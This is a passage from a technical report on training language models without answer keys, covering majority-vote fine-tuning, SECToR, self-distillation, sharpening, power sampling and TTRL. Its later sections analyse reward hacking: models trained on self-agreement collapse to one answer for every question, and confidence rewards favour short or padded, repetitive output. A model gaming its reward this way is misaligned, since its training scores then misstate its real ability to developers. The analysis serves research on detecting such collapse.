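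Huang and colleagues apply no confidence threshold, but a question adds more traces to the training set when its winning answer has more votes. For example, 30 votes add 30 traces and 6 votes add 6. On GSM8K, answers with more votes were more often correct, so most of the wrong answers added few traces.

| PaLM 540B on GSM8K | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Answer without a trace | 17.9% | 32.2% |
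| One trace | 56.5% | 73.5% |
| Majority vote | 74.4% | 82.1% |

After training, a single trace was almost as accurate as the majority vote over 32 samples had been before. Fine-tuning had moved most of the vote's benefit into the weights, so the model could get it from one sample per question. The reasoning in the traces was important for this gain. When Huang and colleagues trained on the majority answers without the traces, accuracy with one trace rose only to 61.6%.

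The model's uncertainty probably fell as well, as we would expect from Wu and colleagues' comparison. The best sampling temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.2, and Huang and colleagues believe this is because training had reduced the entropy of the model's outputs. Accuracy rose in this case, but other label-free methods have had problems when a model became more certain of its mistakes.

### Storing the result of reasoning in direct answers

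The methods described so far mostly train a model to write better traces. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning is a Policy Improvement Operator*, Zhang and Parkes (2023) instead trained a model to answer without a trace. Their method, SECToR, has a model solve addition problems with CoT, then trains it to give the same answers immediately. The improved model can use CoT to solve longer additions, and the process repeats.

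The SECToR paper compares its method with AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go. AlphaZero searched for better moves than its network would have picked without searching, then trained the network to pick those moves directly. SECToR uses chain-of-thought reasoning in place of this search.

The model was a version of ByT5 with 582 million weights, which could barely add single digits at first. Zhang and Parkes taught it two skills using correct examples with up to six digits:

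- **Fast addition** gives the answer at once: 141 + 123 = 264.
- **Slow addition** takes one step. It adds the last digits, 1 + 3 = 4, and leaves the smaller problem 14 + 12.

After this training, the model could apply the slow step almost perfectly to seven-digit numbers, which it had never seen, but was poor at adding them directly. It could therefore use the slow step to produce training examples for direct addition. From seven digits on, the model generated all of its own training data.

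Zhang and Parkes used two checks to limit the familiar snowballing of errors in self-training, which they call "error avalanching".

In the first, the model shortens a problem by one digit and answers the rest by fast addition, then shortens it by another digit and answers again. It does this up to five times and takes the majority answer. For 141 + 123, one step leaves 14 + 12 = 26, which gives 264, and two steps leave 1 + 1 = 2, which also gives 264. A mistake in the second step would not affect the first answer.

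The other check has the model solve both a + b and b + a and discards the problem if the results differ. Like semantic entropy, both checks measure agreement. They work well here because a random error in a long addition is unlikely to produce the same wrong number twice.

The model completed 22 rounds of self-training, from 7 to 28 digits, and failed the round for 29. The last successful version could nevertheless add somewhat longer numbers without any written steps:

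| Digits | 1–29 | 30 | 31 | 32 | 33 | 34 | 35 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 98–100 | 88 | 79 | 52 | 26 | 2 | 0 |

Zhang and Parkes attribute the stop to accumulated errors. The pass mark may also have contributed, since a model could advance only if it got all 128 slow additions and 75% of fast ones right. The stopping point varied between runs. A smaller model given correct examples of up to 8 digits reached 24 digits, and a second run of the larger model, given examples of up to 5 digits, reached 21.

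Addition is unusually well suited to self-training because every problem reduces to a slightly shorter one, and swapping the two numbers gives an easy way to check the answer. Few other tasks have both properties, so SECToR is better evidence that a self-training loop can run for many rounds than that it would work on other tasks.

### One model as both teacher and student

Research on training models with self-generated data or rewards has grown quickly. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 and placed 340 in this category, 69% of which appeared in 2026.

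One popular recent approach is on-policy self-distillation. "Distillation" means training a student model to imitate a teacher, and "on-policy" means the student learns from text it wrote itself. In self-distillation, the teacher and student are the same model, but the teacher's prompt also contains a solution.

The student first writes a trace for question x. At each position t in that trace, a program computes two distributions over the next token:

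- student: pₜ = p(· | x, text so far)
- teacher: qₜ = p(· | x, solution, text so far)

Training changes the student's weights to bring pₜ closer to qₜ, averaged over the whole trace. In the restaurant question, suppose the student has written "the tip is 20% of". It might give "80" a probability of 0.6 and "90" a probability of 0.3. The same model might give "90" a probability of 0.8 when its prompt includes a solution ending in 108 (these probabilities are invented). Training then makes "90" more probable at the point where the student was likely to go wrong, whereas STaR would only have discarded the trace.

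The extra context varies between versions. It can be a verified solution, an expert's demonstration, feedback from an environment or the majority answer from the model's own samples. *On-Policy Self-Training* (Sick, Hoyer and colleagues, October 2026) also removes the outside problem set. The model is given a list of topics, such as "Abstract Algebra", and writes a question, a solution and an answer for each.

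Two filters then select from these questions. The first checks consistency, keeping a question only if the model reaches the same answer when it solves the question again and when it solves a paraphrase. The second removes questions that are already easy for the student, meaning that its answer matches the generated answer on every attempt.

The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's, which keeps one bad batch from distorting the next targets. Without averaging, almost all of the gain on MMLU disappeared.

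Sick and colleagues compared several ways of using the same generated data to train Gemma 4 E2B, a small open Google model. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Training | MMLU, no trace | MMLU, with trace | GSM8K, with trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.5 | 69.9 | 72.7 |
| Fine-tuning on the generated solutions | 38.3 | 71.0 | 75.4 |
| Rewarding agreement with the generated answer | 37.3 | 70.7 | 75.0 |
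| On-Policy Self-Training | 47.7 | 71.1 | 80.9 |

The 10.2-point gain on MMLU was measured on answers given without a reasoning trace. When the model could reason first, it scored 69.9% before training, and the method added only 1.2 points. Much of the 10.2-point gain may therefore resemble the gain in SECToR, where training lets a model answer directly what it could previously answer only by reasoning. The GSM8K result is harder to explain this way, because the model wrote traces both before and after training.

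The MMLU figure is probably also slightly too high, because the topics were the exam's own subject names and Sick and colleagues used the settings that scored best on MMLU in their tests.

One experiment tested how much the solution in the teacher's prompt contributes. MMLU accuracy was 40.6% with no solution, 40.2% with a solution to a different question, and 47.7% with the solution to the same question. Most of the gain therefore depended on a relevant solution, and the remaining three points may come from imitating the averaged teacher.

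The method tolerated wrong solutions well. With both filters off and three quarters of the answers replaced with wrong ones, it reached 40.8%, while fine-tuning on the same data fell to 33.1%, below the untrained model. A teacher with a wrong solution in its prompt still uses its own knowledge, so an implausible hint changes its probabilities less. But the method scored about the same with no solution at all, so the wrong solutions may have had little effect either way.

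Accuracy peaked after seven rounds and was slightly lower, at 46.2%, after both twelve and twenty. Errors did not compound, but the model also stopped improving. Sick and colleagues acknowledge that their filter measures consistency, so an error that the model makes every time still enters the training data. When they trained the model on the topics for MMLU, GSM8K and HellaSwag (a test of everyday inference) together, accuracy rose on all three but fell by 4.9 points on a set of harder mathematics problems that no topic had covered.

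## How can a model improve on outputs that contain no new information?

Training PaLM 540B on its own majority answers made it more accurate, although nobody supplied an answer key. This is puzzling, because a model's samples depend only on the question, the model's weights and some random numbers. They can't contain more information about the right answers than the weights do. Information theorists call this the *data-processing inequality*. If T stands for the right answers, W for the weights and S for the samples, then for a fixed set of questions

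I(T; S) ≤ I(T; W),

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The same limit applies to any new weights that a developer computes from W and S. STaR and ReST-EM avoid the puzzle, since an answer key or a unit test brings in information from outside.

### Information that is costly to reach

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, explain such gains by the amount of computation it takes to extract information from a model. (This Huang is different from the other two cited in this report.) The inequality limits how much information the weights contain, but not how hard it is to extract. A sudoku's clues already determine the finished grid, so filling it in adds no information in this sense, but the finished grid is far more useful.

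A program can easily compute the probability of a given response by running the language model over the text and multiplying the probabilities of the tokens. Finding the most probable response is much harder, because even with two possible tokens there are about 10³⁰ responses 100 tokens long. Huang and colleagues prove that this search is NP-hard in the worst case, which means no known algorithm solves every instance quickly. They construct a simple model whose most probable response encodes the solution to the known hard problem of dividing a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them.

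Greedy decoding can miss a model's most probable response. In an example adapted from Karan and Du's *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025), a model writes two tokens and gives "ab" a probability of 0.44, "ba" 0.28 and "bb" 0.28. Greedy decoding picks "b" first, because the two responses that start with "b" have a combined probability of 0.56, and so it ends up with a response of probability 0.28 instead of "ab".

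*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) answers this question by redefining information as the structure that an observer with limited computing power can extract from data. By this definition, the same data can look random to one observer and structured to another, and computation alone can create information.

### Self-reward and sharpening

A *self-reward* is a score computed from the model alone. Huang and colleagues' theorems use the log-probability of the whole response,

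r(x, y) = log π(y | x),

where π is the base model, x the question and y the response, including its trace. *Sharpening* moves the model towards the responses with the highest self-reward, so that the new model's output is approximately

argmax_y r(x, y).

Training does not have to put all of the probability on the most probable response. Once that response has a probability above one half, each of its tokens also has a conditional probability above one half, so greedy decoding will find it.

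The theorems concern how many samples are needed to reach the most probable response. They do not prove that this response is correct, which has to be tested by experiment.

### Best-of-N sampling and its training versions

Best-of-N sampling sharpens a model's output without changing its weights. A program draws N responses, scores each one and returns the one with the highest self-reward. If the most probable response has probability p, then

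N ≥ ln(1/ρ) / p

samples are enough to include it with probability at least 1 − ρ. For a 95% chance, this means 30 samples if p is 0.1 and about 3,000 if p is 0.001.

A user pays this cost again for every question. Huang and colleagues analyse two ways to pay it once, during training. One is to run best-of-N on many questions and fine-tune the model on the winning responses. The other uses reinforcement learning to maximise

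(average self-reward) − β × (distance from the base model),

where the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. The optimum is proportional to π(y | x)^(1 + 1/β), the base model's probabilities raised to a power. With β = 1/3 the power is 4, so a response that was twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable.

Fine-tuning works only if the winning responses appear in the samples. Huang and colleagues measure this with a coverage coefficient, the average of 1/π(y* | x) over questions x, where y* is the model's most probable response and π(y* | x) is its probability. A low coefficient means good coverage. If y* has probability 0.5 on half the questions and 0.001 on the rest, the coefficient is (2 + 1,000)/2 = 501, almost all of it from the harder half. The number of samples needed for fine-tuning grows in proportion to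 the coefficient. In the worst case, no method that only samples and scores responses can avoid this growth, although drawing more samples for the harder questions reduces the total.

Reinforcement learning can sometimes do better by exploring responses that the base model rarely produces. This works if the model has enough structure for the score of one response to provide information about others. In Huang and colleagues' stylised example, a few known features determine every score, and exploration needs exponentially fewer samples than fine-tuning. Their simpler reinforcement learning method still needs good coverage.

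Huang and colleagues show that a network of the same design may be unable to represent the sharpened distribution, which is another limitation of training but not of best-of-N.

### What the experiments found

Huang and colleagues tested best-of-N with N = 50 on seven models, including four small Microsoft Phi models, Mistral-7B and a version of GPT-3.5. The six tasks were GSM8K, MATH, the true-or-false logic test ProntoQA, and the college biology, physics and chemistry questions from MMLU. Choosing the most probable of the 50 responses beat a single random sample for every model on every task.

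Greedy decoding was harder to beat. Best-of-N beat it on at least one task for every model, and with at least one model on every task, but some combinations of model and task showed no gain or got worse. Most of the benefit came from the first 10 or 20 samples. Accuracy sometimes fell as N rose, either because probability was a poor guide to correctness, as with weak models such as Llama-3.2-3B, or because best-of-N tended to select short responses that left out the reasoning, as with GPT-3.5 on GSM8K.

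Short responses have an advantage because every extra token multiplies the probability by a number below one. Suppose a 100-token trace has an average token probability of 0.97, while a bare five-token answer has an average of 0.6 (these numbers are invented). The bare answer is then more probable, at 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.078 compared with 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.048 for the trace, so this self-reward can select against CoT. Dividing the log-probability by the number of tokens removes the bias, and Huang and colleagues found that this generally gave larger gains. Majority voting also generally gave larger gains. They treat it as sharpening with a different self-reward, the total probability of all responses that share a final answer.

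For most questions, at least one of the 50 responses was correct. However, four of the six tasks offered a fixed set of options, and 50 random guesses at a four-option question would almost certainly include the right one.

Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned models on the winning responses, choosing four combinations that had done well with best-of-N. The gains are relative to the base model's accuracy with greedy decoding, so a 19% gain would raise accuracy from 40% to about 48%.

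| Model and task | Relative gain in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-Mini, MATH | 19.2% |
| Phi-3.5-Mini, ProntoQA | 12.5% |
| Phi-3.5-Mini, GSM8K | 1.8% |
| Mistral-7B, MATH | 8.9% |

These figures are probably somewhat generous because they come from the best checkpoint of each training run. Mistral-7B first got much worse and took about 90% of its training to recover. Training also gave the Phi model only part of the benefit of best-of-N.

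### When self-rewards disagree

Different self-rewards can favour different answers. Suppose a model assigns probability 0.10 to one trace that ends in 7, and 0.05 to each of four traces that end in 9. The other 70 traces have probability 0.01 each, and all end in different answers. The most probable trace gives 7, but a majority vote would tend towards 9, which has a total probability of 0.20.

Raising every trace's probability to a power α and rescaling gradually reverses the vote:

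| Final answer | α = 1 | α = 2 | α = 3 | α = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 10% | 37% | 64% | 80% |
| 9 | 20% | 37% | 32% | 20% |
| Any other | 70% | 26% | 4% | 1% |

If 9 is correct, sharpening to α = 3 raises the chance that a single sample is right from 20% to 32%. But it also makes a vote over many samples return 7.

Yang, Sun and Ma (2026), in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, found this effect in real models. When they took a vote over answers from samples sharpened at α = 4 instead of ordinary samples, scores fell in seven of nine combinations of model and benchmark, by up to 18.5 points. The effect of the same α also varied greatly between questions, because some have a much wider spread of probabilities than others.

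Training also reduces the benefit of repeated attempts. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (2026) analyses a simple case in which training makes a random 30% of tasks either always right or always wrong. The model then keeps only 70% of the base model's gain from repeated sampling. If the base model got 60% of tasks right on the first attempt, training still raises first-attempt accuracy as long as fewer than 12% of all tasks become always wrong.

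### The gap between generating and checking

A developer can also have a model grade its own responses. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measures how much this helps. Its *generation-verification gap* is the accuracy of the responses that pass the model's check minus the accuracy of all the model's responses. It also uses a relative gap, which divides the improvement on each question by the largest improvement possible. If a model is right 60% of the time on a question, and keeping only the responses that pass raises this to 70%, the gap is 10 points and the relative gap is 25%.

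Song and colleagues sampled 128 responses per question from base models of many sizes and had each model check its own responses. Some checks used the probability the model gave to the word "Correct", while others had it reason about the response and then score it. On mathematics, nearly all the checks failed to improve the results of small models such as Llama-2 7B. When models reasoned before scoring, the relative gap grew steadily with pre-training compute.

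The gap also depended on the task. On trivia questions, Qwen2-72B was right 41% of the time, and filtering added less than half a percentage point. Someone who doesn't know a fact usually can't check it either, and computation can't supply it. This result fits the data-processing inequality and resembles the small gains from CoT on commonsense questions.

Small sudoku puzzles gave the opposite result. Filtering raised Qwen2-72B's accuracy from 9% to 26% but did not improve the 7B model's, which was 2%. In theory, checking a sudoku is much easier than solving one, but the model must still be able to check it, so the complexity argument alone is not enough to predict which models will improve.

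When Song and colleagues repeated the loop of filtering and training on GSM8K, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, regardless of model size. Some of the apparent gain in the first round came from models learning the required answer format.

*Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (2025) models how the language model's average uncertainty about its ordinary responses and about its best-of-N responses changes during such training. Neither uncertainty measures correctness, so the theory also relies on the assumption that more certain responses are better.

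### Sampling and training towards one target

Karan and Du sharpen a base model at inference time, without any training. They aim to sample from the *power distribution*, in which each response has a probability proportional to π(y | x)^α, and they use α = 4. Lowering the temperature gives a different distribution because it applies the power to each token separately. In the two-token example with α = 2, a response drawn from the power distribution starts with "a" 55% of the time, because "ab" is the most likely single response. At the matching low temperature, a response starts with "a" only 38% of the time.

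Nobody can list all responses, so Karan and Du approximate the target. Their program repeatedly picks a random point in the response, rewrites everything after it, and accepts or rejects the new version by a rule that favours more probable text. This takes about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B in per cent.

| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval (programming) | GPQA (science) |
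|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| Power sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| RLVR on MATH | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |

Power sampling nearly matches RLVR here, but on MATH500 more than three quarters of its gain is also available from simply lowering the temperature.

Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, prove that power sampling and reinforcement learning on log-probability have the same target distribution, with α = 1 + 1/β. To approximate this target by fine-tuning, they drew power samples for 500 MATH problems, without an answer key, and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on them. The model's accuracy on MATH500 with ordinary sampling rose from 50.8% to 64.3%. At a low temperature it reached 72.2%, about the same as power sampling from the base model (71.4%), with much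 less compute at inference.

Tomihari and Sato also give an exact condition for when sharpening helps. As α rises, expected accuracy on a question changes at the rate

Cov(correctness, log π(y | x)),

the covariance over responses drawn from the current power distribution. In the example with 7 and 9, the correct traces start out more probable than average, so sharpening helps. Slightly above α = 2, the trace ending in 7 has pulled the average above them, and further sharpening does harm. A network with random weights gives the extreme case. Power sampling raised its self-reward while its accuracy stayed at zero.

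Later tests suggest that matching the power distribution exactly matters little. In *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) found that the usual samplers do not converge to this distribution on realistic compute budgets. A variant of best-of-N that periodically keeps the most probable partial responses reproduced most of the samplers' gains. When Talwar and colleagues trained models to match the distribution much more closely, the models were more accurate than low-temperature sampling only if the base model was already fairly good at the task.

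Power sampling has a clearer limit on harder problems. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, found that it added 2 to 4 points on MATH-500 for three base models. Their baseline already used a lowered temperature, which helps explain why the gain is much smaller than Karan and Du's. On AIME problems, power sampling gave no consistent gain. With it, Qwen3-4B scored 9.6% on the 2024 problems and 13.8% on the 2025 problems, compared with 16.7% and 13.3% for greedy decoding and about 23% in both years after RLVR. Power sampling also nearly doubled the share of AIME responses that ended in repetition. Repetitive text can be highly probable, so these may be cases where a highly probable response is wrong.

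### Sharpening compared with falling entropy

Sharpening is a better basis than falling entropy for comparing sampling methods, such as best-of-N, with training on the samples they select. It scores every response with the base model's original probabilities, so the target is fixed in advance, whereas entropy can fall even when the model settles on an answer that was improbable at the start. With Tomihari and Sato's covariance, researchers can also measure what Wu and colleagues assumed without proof about certainty and correctness, though they need labelled answers to do so.

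The sharpening theory fits iterative CoT less well. Earlier traces change the model's probabilities, and nothing guarantees that the responses they make most likely are ones the base model would have rated highly without them. Sharpening also doesn't explain why a single trace helps. Huang and colleagues point out that their training stores the result of drawing many samples in parallel, whereas a trace performs serial computation.

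The theory also fits classic self-training poorly. For Frei and colleagues' classifier, raising the probabilities to a power just lengthens the weight vector β, which leaves every predicted label unchanged. A digit classifier has only ten possible outputs, so no search is needed to find the most probable one. Its gains from self-training must come from the structure of the unlabelled data.

In *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) propose a theory that may apply more broadly. They describe self-improvement as a search for the most compressible set of answers to many questions, in which the answers best predict one another. They prove that this amounts to preferring answers with a short joint description, and that a pretrained model is a good starting point for judging which descriptions are short. The answer to one question can correct the answer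 to another, much as the other points turn the classifier in Frei and colleagues' theorem. The supporting experiments are still preliminary.

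## What happens when a model's own agreement or confidence is the only training signal?

A developer can run reinforcement learning without an answer key by rewarding a model for agreeing with itself or for being confident. At first this often works nearly as well as training on correct answers. With longer training on many questions, the reward usually keeps rising while accuracy falls, sometimes to almost zero.

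### Rewarding the majority answer

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, turned the majority vote into a reward. TTRL stands for "test-time reinforcement learning", because the model trains on the test questions themselves, without their answers. The model writes 64 responses to each question, and a program finds the most frequent final answer. Each response y then gets the reward

r(y) = 1 if its answer matches the majority answer, and 0 otherwise.

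Training then proceeds as in RLVR. In 2022, Huang, Gu and colleagues fine-tuned PaLM 540B on a single set of labels, the original model's majority answers. TTRL takes a new vote at every update, so its labels change as the model does.

The table shows accuracy in per cent before and after this training. AMC, like AIME, is a mathematics contest.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
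| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |

Some of this gain probably did not come from improved mathematical ability. Before training, the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 26% of the easiest MATH-500 problems and 22% of the hardest, so difficulty was not its main obstacle. TTRL raised its accuracy to 71% on the easiest problems and 39% on the hardest. Its average response to the easiest problems fell from 2,339 tokens to 624. Responses could not exceed 3,072 tokens, so the model may largely have learned to stop and state an answer.

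On AIME 2024, the labels chosen by vote were initially right for only 37% of the questions, but 92% of the individual rewards were correct, which Zuo and colleagues call a "lucky hit". Suppose eight responses to the restaurant question, whose answer is 108, end in 96, 96, 90, 100, 88, 110, 120 and 84. The wrong answer 96 wins the vote, but the other six responses are also wrong, so their rewards of zero are correct.

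The 92% is less impressive than it looks, because the model was right about 13% of the time. A program that gave every response zero would be correct about 87% of the time, and the model would learn nothing from it. In the restaurant example, training makes only the two responses with the answer 96 more probable.

### Rewarding confidence

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, dropped the vote and rewarded *self-certainty*:

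r(y) = average over the tokens of KL(U ‖ pₜ).

pₜ is the model's distribution over the next token at position t, U gives every token the same probability, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. With only two tokens, a 50–50 split would score 0 bits and a 90–10 split would score 0.74 bits.

Prabhudesai, Chen and Ippoliti (2025), in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, used low entropy as the reward:

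r(y) = −(average over the tokens of H(pₜ)).

The two splits would score −1 and −0.47. This score is the entropy term from Grandvalet and Bengio's 2004 method, without the term that fits the model to labelled data. Any link between the model's confidence and correctness therefore comes from what it learned earlier. Prabhudesai and colleagues still report gains for Qwen, Mistral and Llama models.

Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on the MATH problems with several rewards. The figures are percentage accuracy, and the last two columns are programming tests.

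| Reward | GSM8K | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 67.3 | 54.4 | 9.3 | 23.6 |
| Correct answers | 82.6 | 63.6 | 8.5 | 34.1 |
| Majority vote | 82.0 | 63.6 | 8.6 | 29.9 |
| Self-certainty | 79.2 | 61.2 | 15.3 | 41.6 |

Training on self-certainty gave slightly worse results on mathematics than training on correct answers, but better results on programming, which the model had not practised. Zhao and colleagues say this is because self-certainty rewards the whole trace and not only the final answer. The smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B went from 9% to 53% on MATH500. Before training it had produced repetitive text, so much of that gain must come from writing coherent solutions at all.

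### How a vote reinforces itself

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of training on a model's own agreement or confidence. It argues that all such rewards sharpen the model's initial distribution, and it works through the case of majority voting. (The first author is not the He who developed Semi-CoT.)

Let π be the model at the start of a round, and let p be the share of its responses that end in the majority answer. An ideal update finds the new model that maximises

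(average reward) − β × (distance from π),

where the distance is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The solution multiplies the probability of each response by e^(r(y)/β) and rescales. Responses with the majority answer are multiplied by e^(1/β), and all others by 1, so the new share is

p′ = p e^(1/β) / (p e^(1/β) + 1 − p).

Dividing this by 1 − p′ gives a simpler form:

p′ / (1 − p′) = e^(1/β) × p / (1 − p).

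Each ideal round therefore multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β), or about 2.72 when β = 1. Suppose the majority answer is wrong and starts with a 40% share, while the correct answer has 25%.

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority answer (wrong) | 40% | 64% | 83% | 93% |
| Correct answer | 25% | 15% | 7% | 3% |

The top row would be the same if the majority answer were right, because correctness appears nowhere in the formula.

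The share keeps growing only because each round measures distance from the latest model. The usual penalty, for moving away from the base model, would stop the share at 64% in this example. In practice, developers set β far too low to stop it there. At β = 0.005, the factor is e^200. He and colleagues used no penalty by default, and adding one of this size delayed collapse by only about 40 steps.

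### What the convergence theorem needs

In their theorem on repeated updates that need not be ideal, He and colleagues assume that the majority answer to a question never changes and that its share rises in every round. They conclude that the share approaches 100% geometrically, with the remaining gap shrinking by a factor of e^(−1/β) per round.

Assuming only that the share rises is too weak for this, because a share could go from 40% to 45%, 47.5% and 48.75%, rising forever without passing 50%. The proof in the appendix relies on a stronger assumption, that every update covers at least a fixed fraction η of the way to the ideal share. In the long run, each round then multiplies the gap between the share and 100% by at most 1 − η(1 − e^(−1/β)). With β = 1 and η = 0.1, that factor is about 0.94. The stated rate of e^(−1) ≈ 0.37 holds only if every update reaches the ideal share.

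One inequality in the proof is also reversed. The conclusion still holds because the share never drops below its starting value, so each update closes at least a fixed part of the gap.

He et al. checked the assumptions by training on four problems, one at a time, with 1,024 samples per vote. On each problem, the majority answer stayed the same, and its share of the samples rose from between 7% and 15% to about 99% within 50 steps.

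When a model trains on many questions together, its majority answers change. He and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 50.8% with a majority vote over 1,024 samples before TTRL, and 68.1% with a single response after it. (They describe the test as AIME 2024, but the trained scores match those that Zuo and colleagues report for AMC.) If the majority answers had stayed the same, a fully trained model would have scored exactly 50.8%. The model uses the same weights for every question, so what it learns from one can correct its answer to another, as in Frei and colleagues' theorem about classifiers.

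*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates two kinds of voting error on a single question. More samples can fix an error caused by unlucky sampling, but if the model's most probable answer is wrong, correcting it generally takes outside supervision. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a cycle in which a popular wrong answer gains votes each round, and breaks it by checking answers with a tool.

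He and colleagues only sketch how their argument extends to other rewards. The sketch covers EMPO, which rewards each response with the share of samples that have the same meaning, so the answers 9, 9 and 27 would earn 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3. Of these rewards, EMPO's is the closest to semantic entropy. The sketch does not cover self-certainty, because an improbable response can also contain positions where the model is very sure of the next token.

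### Early success and later collapse

In their main experiments, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO-17k, a set of about 17,000 contest problems, and tested it on AIME and AMC. For a while, training on the majority vote matched or beat training on the correct answers. Then test accuracy fell while the vote reward kept rising.

Across five different rewards, training eventually made the model worse at nearly every setting tested for temperature, batch, distance penalty and number of samples. The most stable combination lasted about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data. The model collapsed sooner with more samples per vote, even though more samples should give better labels. With 32 samples it collapsed within 180 steps, while with 8 it remained stable for a full pass. Larger models also collapsed sooner, with Qwen3-4B failing before Qwen3-1.7B.

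| Reward | Formula | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 1 if the answer wins the vote | Slow decline |
| Self-certainty | average of KL(U ‖ pₜ) | Slow decline |
| Probability | product of the token probabilities | Very short answers |
| Token-level entropy | −(average of H(pₜ)) | Repetition |
| Trajectory-level entropy | average log-probability of the tokens | Repetition |

As in best-of-N sampling, the product of token probabilities favours short answers. Using the geometric mean instead removes that bias, but then padding can raise the score. If a trace has a mean token probability of 0.80, adding an equally long stretch of repeated text at 0.99 raises the mean to 0.89.

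He et al. conclude that collapse is inevitable, which goes slightly beyond their results, since some of their self-certainty runs neither collapsed nor improved much.

They also propose using the time to collapse to predict which base models would gain most from ordinary RLVR. Across seven models the prediction was good, and it took 5.6 times fewer tokens than training each model on correct answers. Measuring collapse requires correct answers, even though they say the method needs none, because they define collapse as the step where the vote's rewards agree with the true rewards less than 1% of the time.

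### Learning from wrong answers

He and colleagues trained the model separately on each of 25 MATH500 problems, with a reward based on trajectory-level entropy. Training turned the model's greedy answer from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, it only made the model more confident in its first answer. The effect of training depended on whether the response with the highest reward was usually correct.

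Training on a wrong answer could still improve a model's answers to other problems. He et al. took six problems on which the highest-reward response was mostly wrong and trained on each separately. Every time, the model's answers to the same two other problems changed from wrong to right. However, these two had also improved when the model trained on them directly. Its most confident responses to them were already mostly correct, so any general increase in confidence would tend to correct its answers. The experiment does not show how often such training turns a correct answer into a wrong one.

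A broader test used 32 contest problems on which the base model's most common answer was wrong and had more than 40% of the votes. After 100 steps, the most common answers were still all wrong, but accuracy on AIME and AMC had improved. Since the labels were wrong, the gain probably came from something else, such as better formatting or generally sharper outputs. Training with random rewards on the same 32 problems would show whether the votes contributed anything.

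Small datasets were also safer. In runs of 600 training steps, sets of 512 or more problems caused collapse, but sets of 32 or 128 did not. The model moved about half as far from its starting point with 32 problems as with 512. He and colleagues suggest that on small sets the model adjusts to a few particular questions without changing its general behaviour. Training on the 40 AMC problems also remained stable, which helps explain why TTRL looked so reliable on small test sets.

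### The shortcut behind the collapse

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on its own majority votes and roughly doubled its accuracy on contest problems. On the DAPO problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply, while training on correct answers continued to bring gradual gains. After the collapse, the model produced nearly random tokens followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question.

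Giving the same answer to every question earns the maximum reward, because the responses always agree. In He and colleagues' theorem, each question instead keeps its initial majority answer. Accuracy on the training questions would then settle at the level of the base model's majority vote, which is usually better than a single response, but in these runs it fell towards zero. The per-question formula explains how the model becomes certain, but it doesn't explain this collapse, which happens because one answer can earn the reward on every question.

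Shafayat and colleagues' remedies fit this explanation. The researchers had the base model vote once on the answers, kept those labels fixed, and rewarded the model for matching them during training. Giving every question the same answer no longer earned a reward, and training stayed stable with about the same accuracy. *Co-rewarding* (2025) likewise reduces collapse by separating the reward from the model being trained or by comparing answers across different versions of a question.

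Fixed labels are not enough to preserve accuracy if the model also stops writing new responses. He et al. collected one batch of responses, kept the rewards fixed and made 1,024 updates. Agreement with the old votes reached 100%, while accuracy on the test problems dropped to zero.

Shafayat and colleagues also delayed the collapse by training only on the third of the problems where the model's answers had the clearest majorities. A developer can instead stop training when accuracy peaks. Holding out 1% of the DAPO problems, along with their correct answers, was enough to find that point, since accuracy peaked at about the same step on every test set.

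The peak in accuracy is harder to spot without correct answers to check against. In *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran 15 rounds of a loop in which one model writes questions and another answers them, with majority votes as labels. Accuracy peaked in round 4 and later declined, but neither entropy nor output diversity clearly signaled this. Fitting a small language model to each round's text and measuring how much harder the next round's text was to predict worked better. By round 3 the difference had reached zero, so the loop was no longer producing anything new.

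### Collapse with an outside grader

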